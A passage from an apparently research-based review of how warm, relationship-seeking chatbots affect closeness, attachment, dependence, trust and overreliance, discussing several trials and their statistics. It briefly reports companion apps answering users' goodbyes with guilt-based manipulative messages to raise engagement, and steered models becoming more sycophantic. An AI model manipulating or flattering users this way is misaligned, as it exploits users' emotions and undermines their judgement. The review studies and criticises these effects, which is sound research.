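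For the second study, the researchers had the model check each draft, rewrite it in casual Korean and express empathy only when its persona shared the user's concern. Closeness after the first set of questions was 2.86, compared with 2.26 in the first study. The two studies had different participants, so the revisions may not explain the difference. About 19 per cent of those whose chatbot had a similar or neutral persona had a new complaint, that it was excessively positive or empathetic.

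### Similarity between user and model

In Hong and colleagues' first study, participants felt closer to a persona with the opposite traits and tastes than to one that shared their own, although people tend to feel closer to others who resemble them. The second study found no clear difference. The first study had about ten people for each persona, so its result could easily be due to chance.

*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) found that people rate an AI more highly when it is similar to them. In each of three experiments, participants knew they were talking to an AI. They chatted with two versions of it and then rated both on six statements, including "I enjoyed our conversation" and "I felt that they understood me". The third experiment, with 100 people, tested similarity most directly. One version of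 GPT-4.1 was told to write like someone with the participant's own personality, and the other like someone with the exact opposite personality. Of the participants, 64 per cent rated the matching version higher, and its average advantage was 0.57 standard deviations.

Part of that advantage may have come from the matching version being more pleasant. It wrote many more positive messages and fewer negative ones, presumably because most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable and calm, which makes their opposites disagreeable and anxious. The preference for the matching version was strongest among agreeable people, whose opposites would have been the least pleasant company. Two of the six statements were also directly about whether the AI seemed similar or different, so a successful imitation would raise the score even if nobody felt closer.

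The results of the first experiment are harder to explain by pleasantness. GPT-4 imitated either an anxious or a calm person, and participants overall much preferred the calm version. But the more anxious participants were, the higher they rated the anxious version, even though it was gloomier. Their answers to individual questions suggest they felt more similar to it and better understood by it. In the second experiment, extroverts also rated the extroverted version higher, but introverts showed no preference for the introverted one.

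Another difference is that Castiello and colleagues' participants used both versions, which makes a contrast in personality easy to notice, while Hong and colleagues' participants used only one. How the chatbot shows its similarity may also matter. One participant in Hong and colleagues' study felt that the matching persona was repeating their answers from the questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

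## Attachment and dependence

The German students who read an invented partner's answers felt closer to it within 15 minutes, but a feeling that arises so quickly may not last. Attachment is a lasting bond, which psychologists recognise partly by behaviour. Harvard D3, a research institute, lists four usual signs: attached people try to stay close to their partner, become distressed when the partner is unavailable, turn to the partner for comfort under stress, and feel secure enough in the relationship to explore the world on their own.

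Suppose Tomas, who lives alone, talks to a companion chatbot every evening. If he messages it from the train just to stay in touch, he is seeking closeness, and if a server failure upsets him for days, he is showing separation distress. He might turn to the chatbot for comfort and tell it about a bad medical result before he tells anyone else. He might also draw security from it, if he finds it easier to go to a party full of strangers because he can talk to the chatbot afterwards. That would probably be good for him, so attachment is not in itself a problem.

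Researchers disagree about whether bonds with chatbots meet this standard. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that these bonds draw on the same psychological systems through which people give and receive care. Some users do feel distress at separation. When the companion app Soulmate closed, users reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems, according to *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes grief among users whose companion's personality changed after an update. But *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people can find their bonds with robots and chatbots meaningful, but that the studies don't show these bonds amount to true attachment or a distinct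 behavioural addiction. Grief is only one of the four signs, and people also grieve when a television series is cancelled. To make a convincing case for attachment, researchers would need to find the other signs in the same users.

### Frequent use, liking and wanting

People can use a chatbot heavily without being attached to it. An accountant might open one 40 times a day to check formulas and still happily switch to a rival product. De Freitas cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming, though few people would say they were emotionally attached to a word game. Companies can also increase use without deepening users' affection. De Freitas also cites an audit of six companion apps, in which five answered users' goodbyes with manipulative messages,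 such as appeals to guilt, and these messages increased engagement.

Dependence is a need that a person finds hard to control or give up, even when meeting it does them little good. Hours of use measure it poorly. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' accounts of their own dependence on AI did not match existing scales, especially those based on time. Those who considered themselves dependent gave the statement "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" a median rating of only 2.5 out of 5.

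Addiction research distinguishes liking from wanting. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or continue it. They usually rise and fall together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette and barely enjoy it. Rising wanting combined with falling liking is therefore a possible sign of dependence, though not proof of it. Excitement also fades in good marriages while attachment deepens, but a good marriage still provides understanding and support.

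### An adjustable push on the model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether liking and wanting separate when people talk repeatedly to a relationship-seeking model, one that presents itself as a social partner. The models presented themselves this way through humour, a distinct personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user.

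The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, an adjustable push on the model's internal state. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and between layers it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector, v, is another list of the same length. At one chosen layer, the program adds a multiple of v to the activations, h:

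h′ = h + λv

The multiplier λ, which serves as the dose, makes the model more relationship-seeking when positive and colder and more formal when negative. At 0, the model behaves as usual.

To find v, Kirk and colleagues used 15,896 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply, r₊, with a relationship-avoiding one, r₋. If P(r) is the probability of a reply from the ordinary model and Pᵥ(r) its probability after the push, the quantity that matters is

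m = log(Pᵥ(r₊) / P(r₊)) − log(Pᵥ(r₋) / P(r₋)).

If adding the vector v doubles the probability of the relationship-seeking reply and halves that of the other, m = ln 4, or about 1.39. Training adjusts v so that m is positive when the program adds v and negative when it subtracts v. Unlike fine-tuning, this training leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The trials used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, steered at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a calibration study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with the dose, and the replies stayed coherent. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. When simulated users asked models to change their manner, models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

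### The two trials

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census by age, gender and race. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a dose, a topic area (emotional matters or political debates) and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 reached the final session.

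Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. They came from the same pool, but people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other. The comparison between one session and a month of sessions is therefore not randomised, unlike the comparisons between doses within each trial.

Most of the results compare the two positive doses, which make the model friendly, with the two negative ones, which make it deliberately distant. The difference between these is probably larger than the effect of making an ordinary chatbot friendlier.

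### Less appeal, more distress at parting

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19, so about half of the change came from participants finding the relationship-avoiding models more engaging over time. Participants found the two kinds of model equally helpful.

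The relationship-seeking models scored higher on all four weekly measures that Kirk and colleagues used as markers of attachment:

| Weekly measure, 0 to 100 | What participants rated | Advantage of relationship-seeking models |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected, understood and noticed | 10.3 |
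| Reliance | Wishing to discuss problems between sessions, and having used the model's information or advice | 2.7 |
| Self-disclosure | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |

Participants who had used relationship-seeking models also scored 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect on this intention a month later. These measures cover three of the four signs of attachment to some degree: distress at separation, a wish for closeness, and a wish to turn to the model with problems. None of them measures whether participants drew security from the model. The reliance score is self-reported and doesn't measure whether anyone followed bad advice.

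Social information processing theory predicts that bonds grow with repeated exchange, and the trial gives it mixed support. Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all doses while perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week, which is not how a friendship normally develops. Both changes were slightly faster with relationship-seeking models. Whether participants saw the model as more of a friend or more of a tool did not clearly change after the first week.

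Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model. Some of it may have been regret that a pleasant, paid routine was ending, since 93 per cent said they had enjoyed the study. That regret could raise distress at every dose, but it wouldn't easily explain the 6-point difference between friendly and distant models.

Giving the model a memory made little difference to most outcomes, which suggests that forgetting does not explain the fall in perceived understanding. Forgetting was a plausible cause because social information processing theory assumes that partners build up knowledge of each other. Participants clearly noticed the memory, rating how well the model remembered earlier conversations at 83.6 with it and 33.0 without it. Even among participants whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking model found it more personalised.

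### Why a moderate dose had the most effect

Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil when a machine shows too much emotion or claims too much lived experience. They tested no doses between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the peak could lie somewhat to either side of 0.5.

They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, which rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 already matched a dose of 0.28, which is slightly closer to the dose with the greatest effect than to the unsteered model.

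The vector changed tone, claimed feelings and self-disclosure together, so the trial can't separate their effects. A chatbot that offers greetings and sympathy but never claims an inner life might create less attachment, or avoid the drop at the highest dose. The vector also made the model more sycophantic. The model's average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than participants experienced. Some of the apparent effects of friendliness may therefore be due to agreement.

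### The goodbye test

People may not know or admit how attached they are, so Kirk and colleagues also observed what participants did. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. After the month-long trial, 44 per cent said goodbye, and they had reported far more separation distress than the others (65.6 against 35.9).

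These figures suggest that the choice to say goodbye partly reflects attachment, but they don't show that friendliness caused it. On average, participants were about as likely to say goodbye to relationship-avoiding models as to relationship-seeking ones. Goodbyes were most common at a moderate dose of friendliness, but they were also fairly common at the coldest dose. There, 15.8 per cent felt more negative after saying goodbye, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent at the other doses. Some people who said goodbye to the coldest models may have hoped for a kind word, while others may have been polite out of habit, as people often are to machines.

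People were also more likely to say goodbye after a month than after a single session (odds ratio 2.02). Kirk and colleagues describe this as twice as likely, but only the odds doubled. If 44 per cent said goodbye after a month, the ratio implies that about 28 per cent did so after one session. People weren't randomly assigned to the two trials, so the gap could also reflect who was willing to return every weekday for a month.

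### Signs of dependence in individuals

Averages can hide people who react differently, so Kirk and colleagues estimated separate trends in liking and wanting for each participant. They measured liking by combining ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was, and wanting by the separation distress score.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

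The researchers treat a fall in liking combined with a rise in wanting as a sign that dependency may be forming. Roughly 25 per cent of people who used a relationship-seeking model showed this pattern, against 21 per cent of those who used a relationship-avoiding one. The difference of 4.3 percentage points amounts to one extra person for every 23. It was larger, at one extra person for every 11, when people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly model were compared with people who discussed politics with a distant one.

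The pattern is far from a diagnosis because it depends only on the direction of each trend. Someone whose enjoyment slipped from 80 to 78 counts the same as someone who came to dislike the model. Relationship-seeking models started with higher ratings, which left more room for a fall as the novelty wore off, and wanting rose for about two thirds of all participants. The extra cases may therefore be mostly people whose initial enthusiasm had faded. The statistical test also looked only for an increase. A test for a change in either direction would have put the one-in-23 result right at the usual threshold for significance.

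### Trials of well-being

Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to emotional or social health from relationship-seeking that might justify continuing conversations people had come to enjoy less. The estimated effects were 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health, and the margins of error exclude anything more than a small effect in either direction. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but the effect faded over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

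*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a second four-week trial that also found no effect of the assigned version on well-being. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and discussed personal topics, practical topics or whatever they liked. None of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

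This result is weaker evidence against Kirk and colleagues' finding on separation distress than it might seem. Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 981 completed the trial, about 109 in each of its nine groups, and the trial did not compare warm text with cold text. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint report by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed the conversations and found more emotional cues in ChatGPT's text replies than in those of either voice. The engaging voice gave more cues than the neutral one, but users didn't clearly respond with more of their own.

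Phang and colleagues report less loneliness and less dependence among voice users after controlling for how long people chatted. That adjustment could bias the comparison because the study randomly assigned which version people used, but not how long they used it. For example, if voice appeals mainly to sociable people, who then use it for longer, voice and text users with equal hours would have different personalities, even though the original groups were alike.

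The topic of conversation may influence what people want later, whatever the chatbot's tone. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same nine combinations. Emotional support featured in 43.1 per cent of conversations on assigned personal topics and 9.6 per cent of those where participants chose their own subjects. The paper concludes that such support shifts people's preferences even when they haven't chosen it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, emotional topics increased the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points, slightly more than relationship-seeking did.

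Experiments on loneliness give little reason to expect a lasting benefit from a friendly chatbot. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment in which texting a random person every day reduced loneliness, while chatting with a highly supportive chatbot did not. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier even if they enjoy the conversation.

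A chatbot can affect someone's social life even if they are not attached to it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness and increased the time participants spent socialising, although 84.4 per cent used AI mainly for productivity. Some had asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from the chatbot. This suggests that AI can replace some human contact simply because it is convenient, so a rise in loneliness is not evidence of an emotional bond.

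### Heavy users

In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants who chose to chat more had worse outcomes in every condition. Among the tenth who chatted most, contact with other people fell and emotional dependence rose. Chatting may have caused these changes, but the amount of use was not randomly assigned, so people who were becoming lonelier may also have chatted more. Phang and colleagues found that participants who were lonelier at the start tended to have more emotional conversations with ChatGPT.

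The same report includes OpenAI's study of ordinary ChatGPT use. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for signs such as affection, pet names and requests for support, without anyone reading them. A closer analysis covered about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. On most measures, most of these users showed such signs in almost none of their conversations. The most emotional tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over the following weeks, the signs mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased in a small group.

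In the 4,076 replies to OpenAI's survey, only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend, and heavy users reported slightly more distress than others when its voice or personality changed. These results are a poor guide to how common emotional use is in text, because most signs of it were three to ten times as frequent in voice conversations. It is also unclear from them why some people's use became more emotional. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be the model's behaviour or something in the user's life, such as a bereavement.

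Following people for longer doesn't remove this difficulty. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people appeared to account for the link. But someone whose closest friend moves abroad may feel worse, see fewer people and talk to a chatbot more, all for the same reason. Nearly two thirds of the original group were also missing from the second survey, so the results depend on a statistical correction for who dropped out.

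### Relational harm in companion chats

Nguyen and colleagues looked for harm in the conversations themselves. They separate how a person relies on a chatbot from what happens as a result. They use "emotional overreliance" to mean reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, as distinct from accepting a wrong answer. They list 14 relevant kinds of behaviour, such as claiming that only the chatbot can meet one's needs or deferring to it on emotional decisions.

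One classification of relational harm has 35 categories at three levels. Individual harms affect a person's feelings, confidence, privacy or autonomy. Dyadic harms affect a particular relationship, with another person or with the chatbot. Social harms affect someone's wider network. A harm counts only if it is connected to the chatbot. For example, a user's sadness about losing a job counts if the chatbot's reply made it worse, but not if the user merely mentioned it.

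Coders applied both lists to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 63.2 per cent of the conversations and at least one harm in 10.5 per cent. The first figure is high mainly because the list includes mild behaviour. Treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its "life as a spy", appeared in the most conversations, and sharing details of one's private life occurred most often. Clearer signs of dependence were rare. In five conversations users dismissed the need to talk to other people, and in one the user returned compulsively. Just five of the 114 conversations contained 61 per cent of the messages that showed any of the 14 behaviours.

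The behaviours and harms often occurred together, but the study can't establish that one caused the other. Some of the overlap follows from the definitions, since the list of behaviours includes emotional dependence on the AI and the list of harms includes dependency and attachment. Volunteers supplied the conversations, and people with the most painful ones may have kept them private.

Several of the harms arose when users expected care and didn't get it. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked for his name. He replied that it wasn't listening and that he was heartbroken. Another user missed the gifts and poems a chatbot partner once sent and felt guilty for not spending more time with it.

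## Trust, reliance and overreliance

In Kirk and colleagues' study, people reported relying slightly more on friendlier models, but self-reports can't show whether warm wording leads people to accept wrong answers.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. Persuasion is a change of opinion, and reliance is an act. Suppose Amina asks a chatbot whether to repair her old boiler or replace it. If she thinks afterward that the chatbot is honest and knows about boilers, she trusts it. If the conversation makes her doubt that a repair is worthwhile, it has persuaded her. She relies on the chatbot only if she orders the new boiler.

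Amina could be fully persuaded and still do nothing because she can't afford a boiler. She could also distrust the chatbot and follow its advice anyway because it's Sunday and she can't reach a plumber. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concludes that trust ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may report high trust in a system because it agrees with them.

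### Measuring overreliance

Overreliance is the chance that a person accepts an answer, given that it is wrong. Underreliance is the chance that a person rejects an answer, given that it is right:

overreliance = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers given

underreliance = right answers rejected / right answers given

Researchers can calculate these measures only for questions whose correct answer they know. Counting how often people agree with the chatbot is not enough. Suppose a chatbot gives two users the same 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and each user accepts 74 of them.

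| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Underreliance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 54 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 10% | 50% |
| User B | 46 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 23% | 70% |

The two users agree with the chatbot equally often, but user A is much better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. A user who rejected every answer would have an overreliance of zero but an underreliance of 100 per cent, so neither figure is very informative alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers therefore often measure reliance on good and bad outputs separately.

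Agreement can also be a coincidence, if the user already believed what the chatbot went on to say. To detect this, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis review had people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then decide whether to change their answer. The informative cases are those in which the first answer and the advice conflict:

| First answer | Advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the advice |
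|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct reliance on own judgement | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Underreliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

Two other measures can be calculated without a correct answer. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to match the advice. For numerical questions, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who guesses that a bridge is 200 metres long, reads 300 and settles on 250 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Both measures show how much the advice influenced people, but not whether it left them better off.

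### From warmth to trust

Warm wording could increase reliance in two steps, by raising trust and so making people readier to follow the chatbot's answers.

There is some evidence that warmth raises trust. Kadambi and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately in conversations with 58 people. Raising its warmth from minimal to maximal increased trust by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in competence increased it by 2.3 points. Nearly all of the gain from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels, and going from medium to maximal made no detectable difference. In the part of the study on empathy, recognising users' feelings increased trust in the chatbot by half a point, but claiming to share them had no detectable effect.

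*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared reply styles in a study of hypothetical situations. The friendly style, which used phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you", raised users' moral trust in the model but had no effect on their social judgements. The gain in trust was smaller when the model was also sycophantic.

The flood-barrier experiment found no gain in trust. Yazan and colleagues measured emotional trust, meaning how secure and comfortable people felt about relying on the assistant, and what they call competent trust, which despite its name is about whether the assistant is honest and unbiased. Greetings, praise and emoji raised emotional trust by 0.03 points and lowered competent trust by 0.07, and both changes were well within what chance could produce. Fiske and colleagues count sincerity as part of warmth, so one might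 have expected a warm style to raise competent trust.

### From trust to reliance

People who trust chatbots more are more likely to follow them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people a chatbot to help with factual questions. Those with more trust in chatbots agreed more with its answers, right or wrong, and were less likely to check other sources. An extra 1.15 points of trust on a seven-point scale went with roughly double the odds of accepting a wrong answer. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who had more trust in the assistant's competence were also more likely to side with it.

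Neither experiment shows that trust caused the reliance, because both measured trust after people had made their decisions. Someone who has just followed a chatbot's advice has a reason to call chatbots dependable.

Even if the link is causal, warmth may add too little trust to matter much. In the flood-barrier data, a one-point increase in competent trust was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in the chance of siding with the assistant, for a person who was otherwise evenly divided. The 0.6-point gain in trust that Kadambi and colleagues found would then raise that chance by about 4 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different trust scales. An experiment with a few hundred people would probably miss an effect of that size.

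A stronger test is to vary trust through random assignment and see whether behaviour changes with it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a real £97 lottery and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the AI as far more trustworthy than the human advisers (by 0.92 standard deviations) and found its advice more convincing. But donations averaged £25.80 after advice from the AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

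The result shows that a large advantage in trust need not change behaviour, but trust had little room to affect behaviour in this experiment. When the AI and human advisers suggested a sum, both suggested about £36 on average. The amount people intended to give before the conversation accounted for about two thirds of the variation in what they gave. An average can also hide influence if an adviser persuades some people to give more and others to give less. Maier and colleagues also did not vary warmth. Their AI advisers wrote about eight times as many words as the human ones and more often gave facts and reasons, and any of these differences could explain the extra trust.

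Wording does seem to affect reliance when, unlike a greeting, it indicates something about how reliable an answer is. Yazan and colleagues cite a study of an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of uncertainty lowered users' trust and their agreement with its answers. An adviser's record can have a similar effect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared advisers that were right always, half the time or never. A good record made an adviser more persuasive, but the increase was not significantly larger in conversation than when people read static hints. This suggests that people learn how useful a source is from its results, whether or not it converses with them.

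### Warm answers to factual questions

*The Decision to Verify* is the most direct test of whether warmth leads to overreliance, because its questions had known answers. Each participant answered six four-option multiple-choice questions, and the chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. One question was which individual man-eating animal killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress that lived in Nepal and northern India in the late nineteenth century, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito.

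The researchers randomly assigned each participant a neutral or a warm chatbot. To keep the facts the same, they had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", included emotional words and emoji, and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a web search button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Participants rated the warm answers 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral answers 4.78.

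The table shows how the warm style changed the log-odds of each outcome. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if warmth had no effect, and the usual threshold for significance is .05.

| Outcome | Effect of the warm style | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 0.72 | .030 |
| Agreeing with a right answer | 0.66 | .057 |
| Agreeing, all answers together | 0.47 | .077 |
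| Choosing the right option when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | .347 |
| Asking the chatbot anything further | −0.72 | .388 |
| Visiting another AI source | 0.24 | .751 |
| Visiting any other website | −0.59 | .502 |

The effect on wrong answers corresponds to an odds ratio of e^0.72, or about 2.05. If 40 per cent of people would accept a wrong answer in neutral wording, the effect raises that figure to 58 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from 42 to 72 per cent.

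Across the whole group, the same coefficient implies a rise from 40 to about 53 per cent, rather than 58. The statistical model compares people who have the same underlying tendency to agree with the chatbot, but participants differed widely in that tendency, and the warm style makes little difference to someone who nearly always or almost never agrees.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth increased agreement when the chatbot was wrong. They suggest that people become uncertain when a wrong answer conflicts with what they find elsewhere, and that a warm style then makes them more likely to side with the chatbot. But the coefficient for right answers is almost the same, and the 0.06 difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either coefficient. One p-value falls just below the threshold and the other just above it, but that is not evidence that the effects differ. The results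 fit a simpler explanation, that a warm style makes people somewhat more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot tells them. The evidence for that is only suggestive too, since the effect on all answers together missed the threshold.

A general readiness to agree would increase overreliance and reduce underreliance, so how much harm it does depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose users of a neutral chatbot accept 80 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Applying the two coefficients raises these figures to 89 and 58 per cent. If half of the chatbot's answers are wrong, as in the experiment, then for every 100 answers users accept about 4 more right ones and 9 more wrong ones. If it is right 95 times in 100, they accept about 8 more right answers and 1 more wrong one. That wrong answer may still outweigh the 8 right ones if it concerns a drug dose. The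 calculation also assumes that the chatbot stays equally accurate when it becomes warmer, but the models that Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned did not.

People agreed with more wrong answers but did not clearly get more questions wrong, partly because each question had three wrong options. Someone who rejects the mosquito may choose another wrong animal, so accepting the mosquito instead would not lower their score. The accuracy estimate is also very imprecise, and is compatible with a warm style cutting the odds of a right answer by more than half or raising them by a third.

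If warmth did increase agreement, it apparently did not do so by making people check less. Checking seems to have been mostly habit, since 82 people visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 did so for none. When participants explained how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of those considered it a reason not to trust the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth influences people without their noticing. That may be true, but people would also seldom mention warmth if it had no effect on them. The participants may also have been unusual, because most people who started the survey quit when they learned that they had to install the browser extension.

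### A warm assistant against the experts

The flood-barrier experiment measured persuasion and reliance separately. Participants read that experts recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks, which would leave less money for other public services. They decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, before deciding and rating their confidence again. The assistant used the same counterarguments in every version and did not recommend a decision.

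The city and its flood barrier were fictional, so there was no correct decision. Yazan and colleagues could therefore measure whether people followed the assistant, but not whether they relied on it too much. In the table, "tailored" means personalised to the participant's background.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
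| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

The plainest assistant was the most persuasive. In the researchers' statistical model, warmth alone reduced the fall in confidence by 7.16 points and tailoring alone reduced it by 7.06. When both were present, a further 11.25 points offset most of the loss:

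−7.16 − 7.06 + 11.25 = −2.97

A warm, tailored assistant was thus about 3 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference small enough to be chance.

Averaged over the tailored and untailored versions, warmth reduced persuasion by only 1.9 points, which could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that warmth generally makes a chatbot less persuasive. The sample was only large enough to reliably detect effects at least about a third larger than the one reported for warmth alone. When a study of that size finds a significant effect, it tends to overestimate it.

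Trust explains almost none of the lost persuasion. Researchers estimate how much of an effect passes through trust by multiplying the change in trust by the effect associated with each point of trust. Warmth lowered competent trust by 0.068 points, and each point of competent trust went with a 3.48-point larger fall in confidence, so this path contributes about −0.24 points. Warmth raised emotional trust by 0.031 points, and each point of emotional trust went with a 2.94-point smaller fall, so this path contributes about −0.09 points. Together, the two paths account for about a third of a point of the seven points lost.

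Decisions barely differed. Among people who had first approved the budget, 57.1 per cent of those with a neutral assistant and 57.0 per cent of those with a warm one switched to rejecting it. With 291 people, the margin of error is about plus or minus 11 percentage points, so the experiment rules out a large effect of warmth on decisions but not a modest one. The two experiments by Yazan's team may conflict less than they seem to, because the wide range of plausible effects on wrong answers in the fact-checking experiment includes some too small for the flood-barrier experiment to detect reliably.

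More than half of the people who had approved the budget changed their minds after a short conversation with the assistant, whichever version they used, compared with only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected it. The arguments, or simply hearing the other side, evidently had far more influence than the style.

### Why warmth had so little effect

Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth matters mainly when people are uncertain, and that uncertainty mattered little in a fictional task where mistakes had no personal consequences. But the participants had good reason to be unsure, because they knew nothing about the flood barrier beforehand and had just heard experts and an assistant disagree. The idea also comes from the fact-checking experiment, whose results for right and wrong answers give it little support.

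Low stakes don't easily explain the result either. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to overrely on AI when a correct answer is worth much more to them than the effort of finding it. People with nothing to lose should therefore have been more willing to let a pleasant tone guide them. The fact-checking experiment also had low stakes, paying ten pence per question. Low stakes matter more as a limitation of both experiments, since people may behave differently when their own savings or health are involved.

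The warm assistant may have been less persuasive about a public budget because its emoji made it seem less competent, as smileys did for people writing emails at work. But the warm chatbot in the fact-checking experiment also used emoji, and people agreed with it more, if anything. The chatbots' different roles may explain more. An assistant that praises a question and then argues against the experts can come across as a salesperson, whereas a chatbot that names an animal isn't promoting anything. Yazan and colleagues mention that praise and tailoring may signal an intent to persuade, but they did not measure whether participants saw it that way.

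The most plausible reason the warm styles didn't increase trust is that ordinary chatbots are already warm. Participants rated the warmth of the neutral versions at 4.78 in the fact-checking experiment and 4.49 in the flood-barrier experiment, both above the scale's midpoint of 4. The warm styles raised these ratings by only about 0.9 points. The midpoint is an arbitrary standard, but this explanation fits Kadambi and colleagues' finding that trust stopped rising once their chatbot was moderately warm. If a chatbot without special instructions is already near that level, extra greetings and emoji would add little trust.

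Both experiments therefore measure the effect of making an ordinary chatbot warmer. That is the relevant comparison for a company deciding whether to add exclamation marks, but it can't show whether people would follow a cold, curt chatbot just as readily. An already warm baseline can explain why more warmth didn't help, but not why it made the assistant less persuasive.

### A cheerful financial adviser

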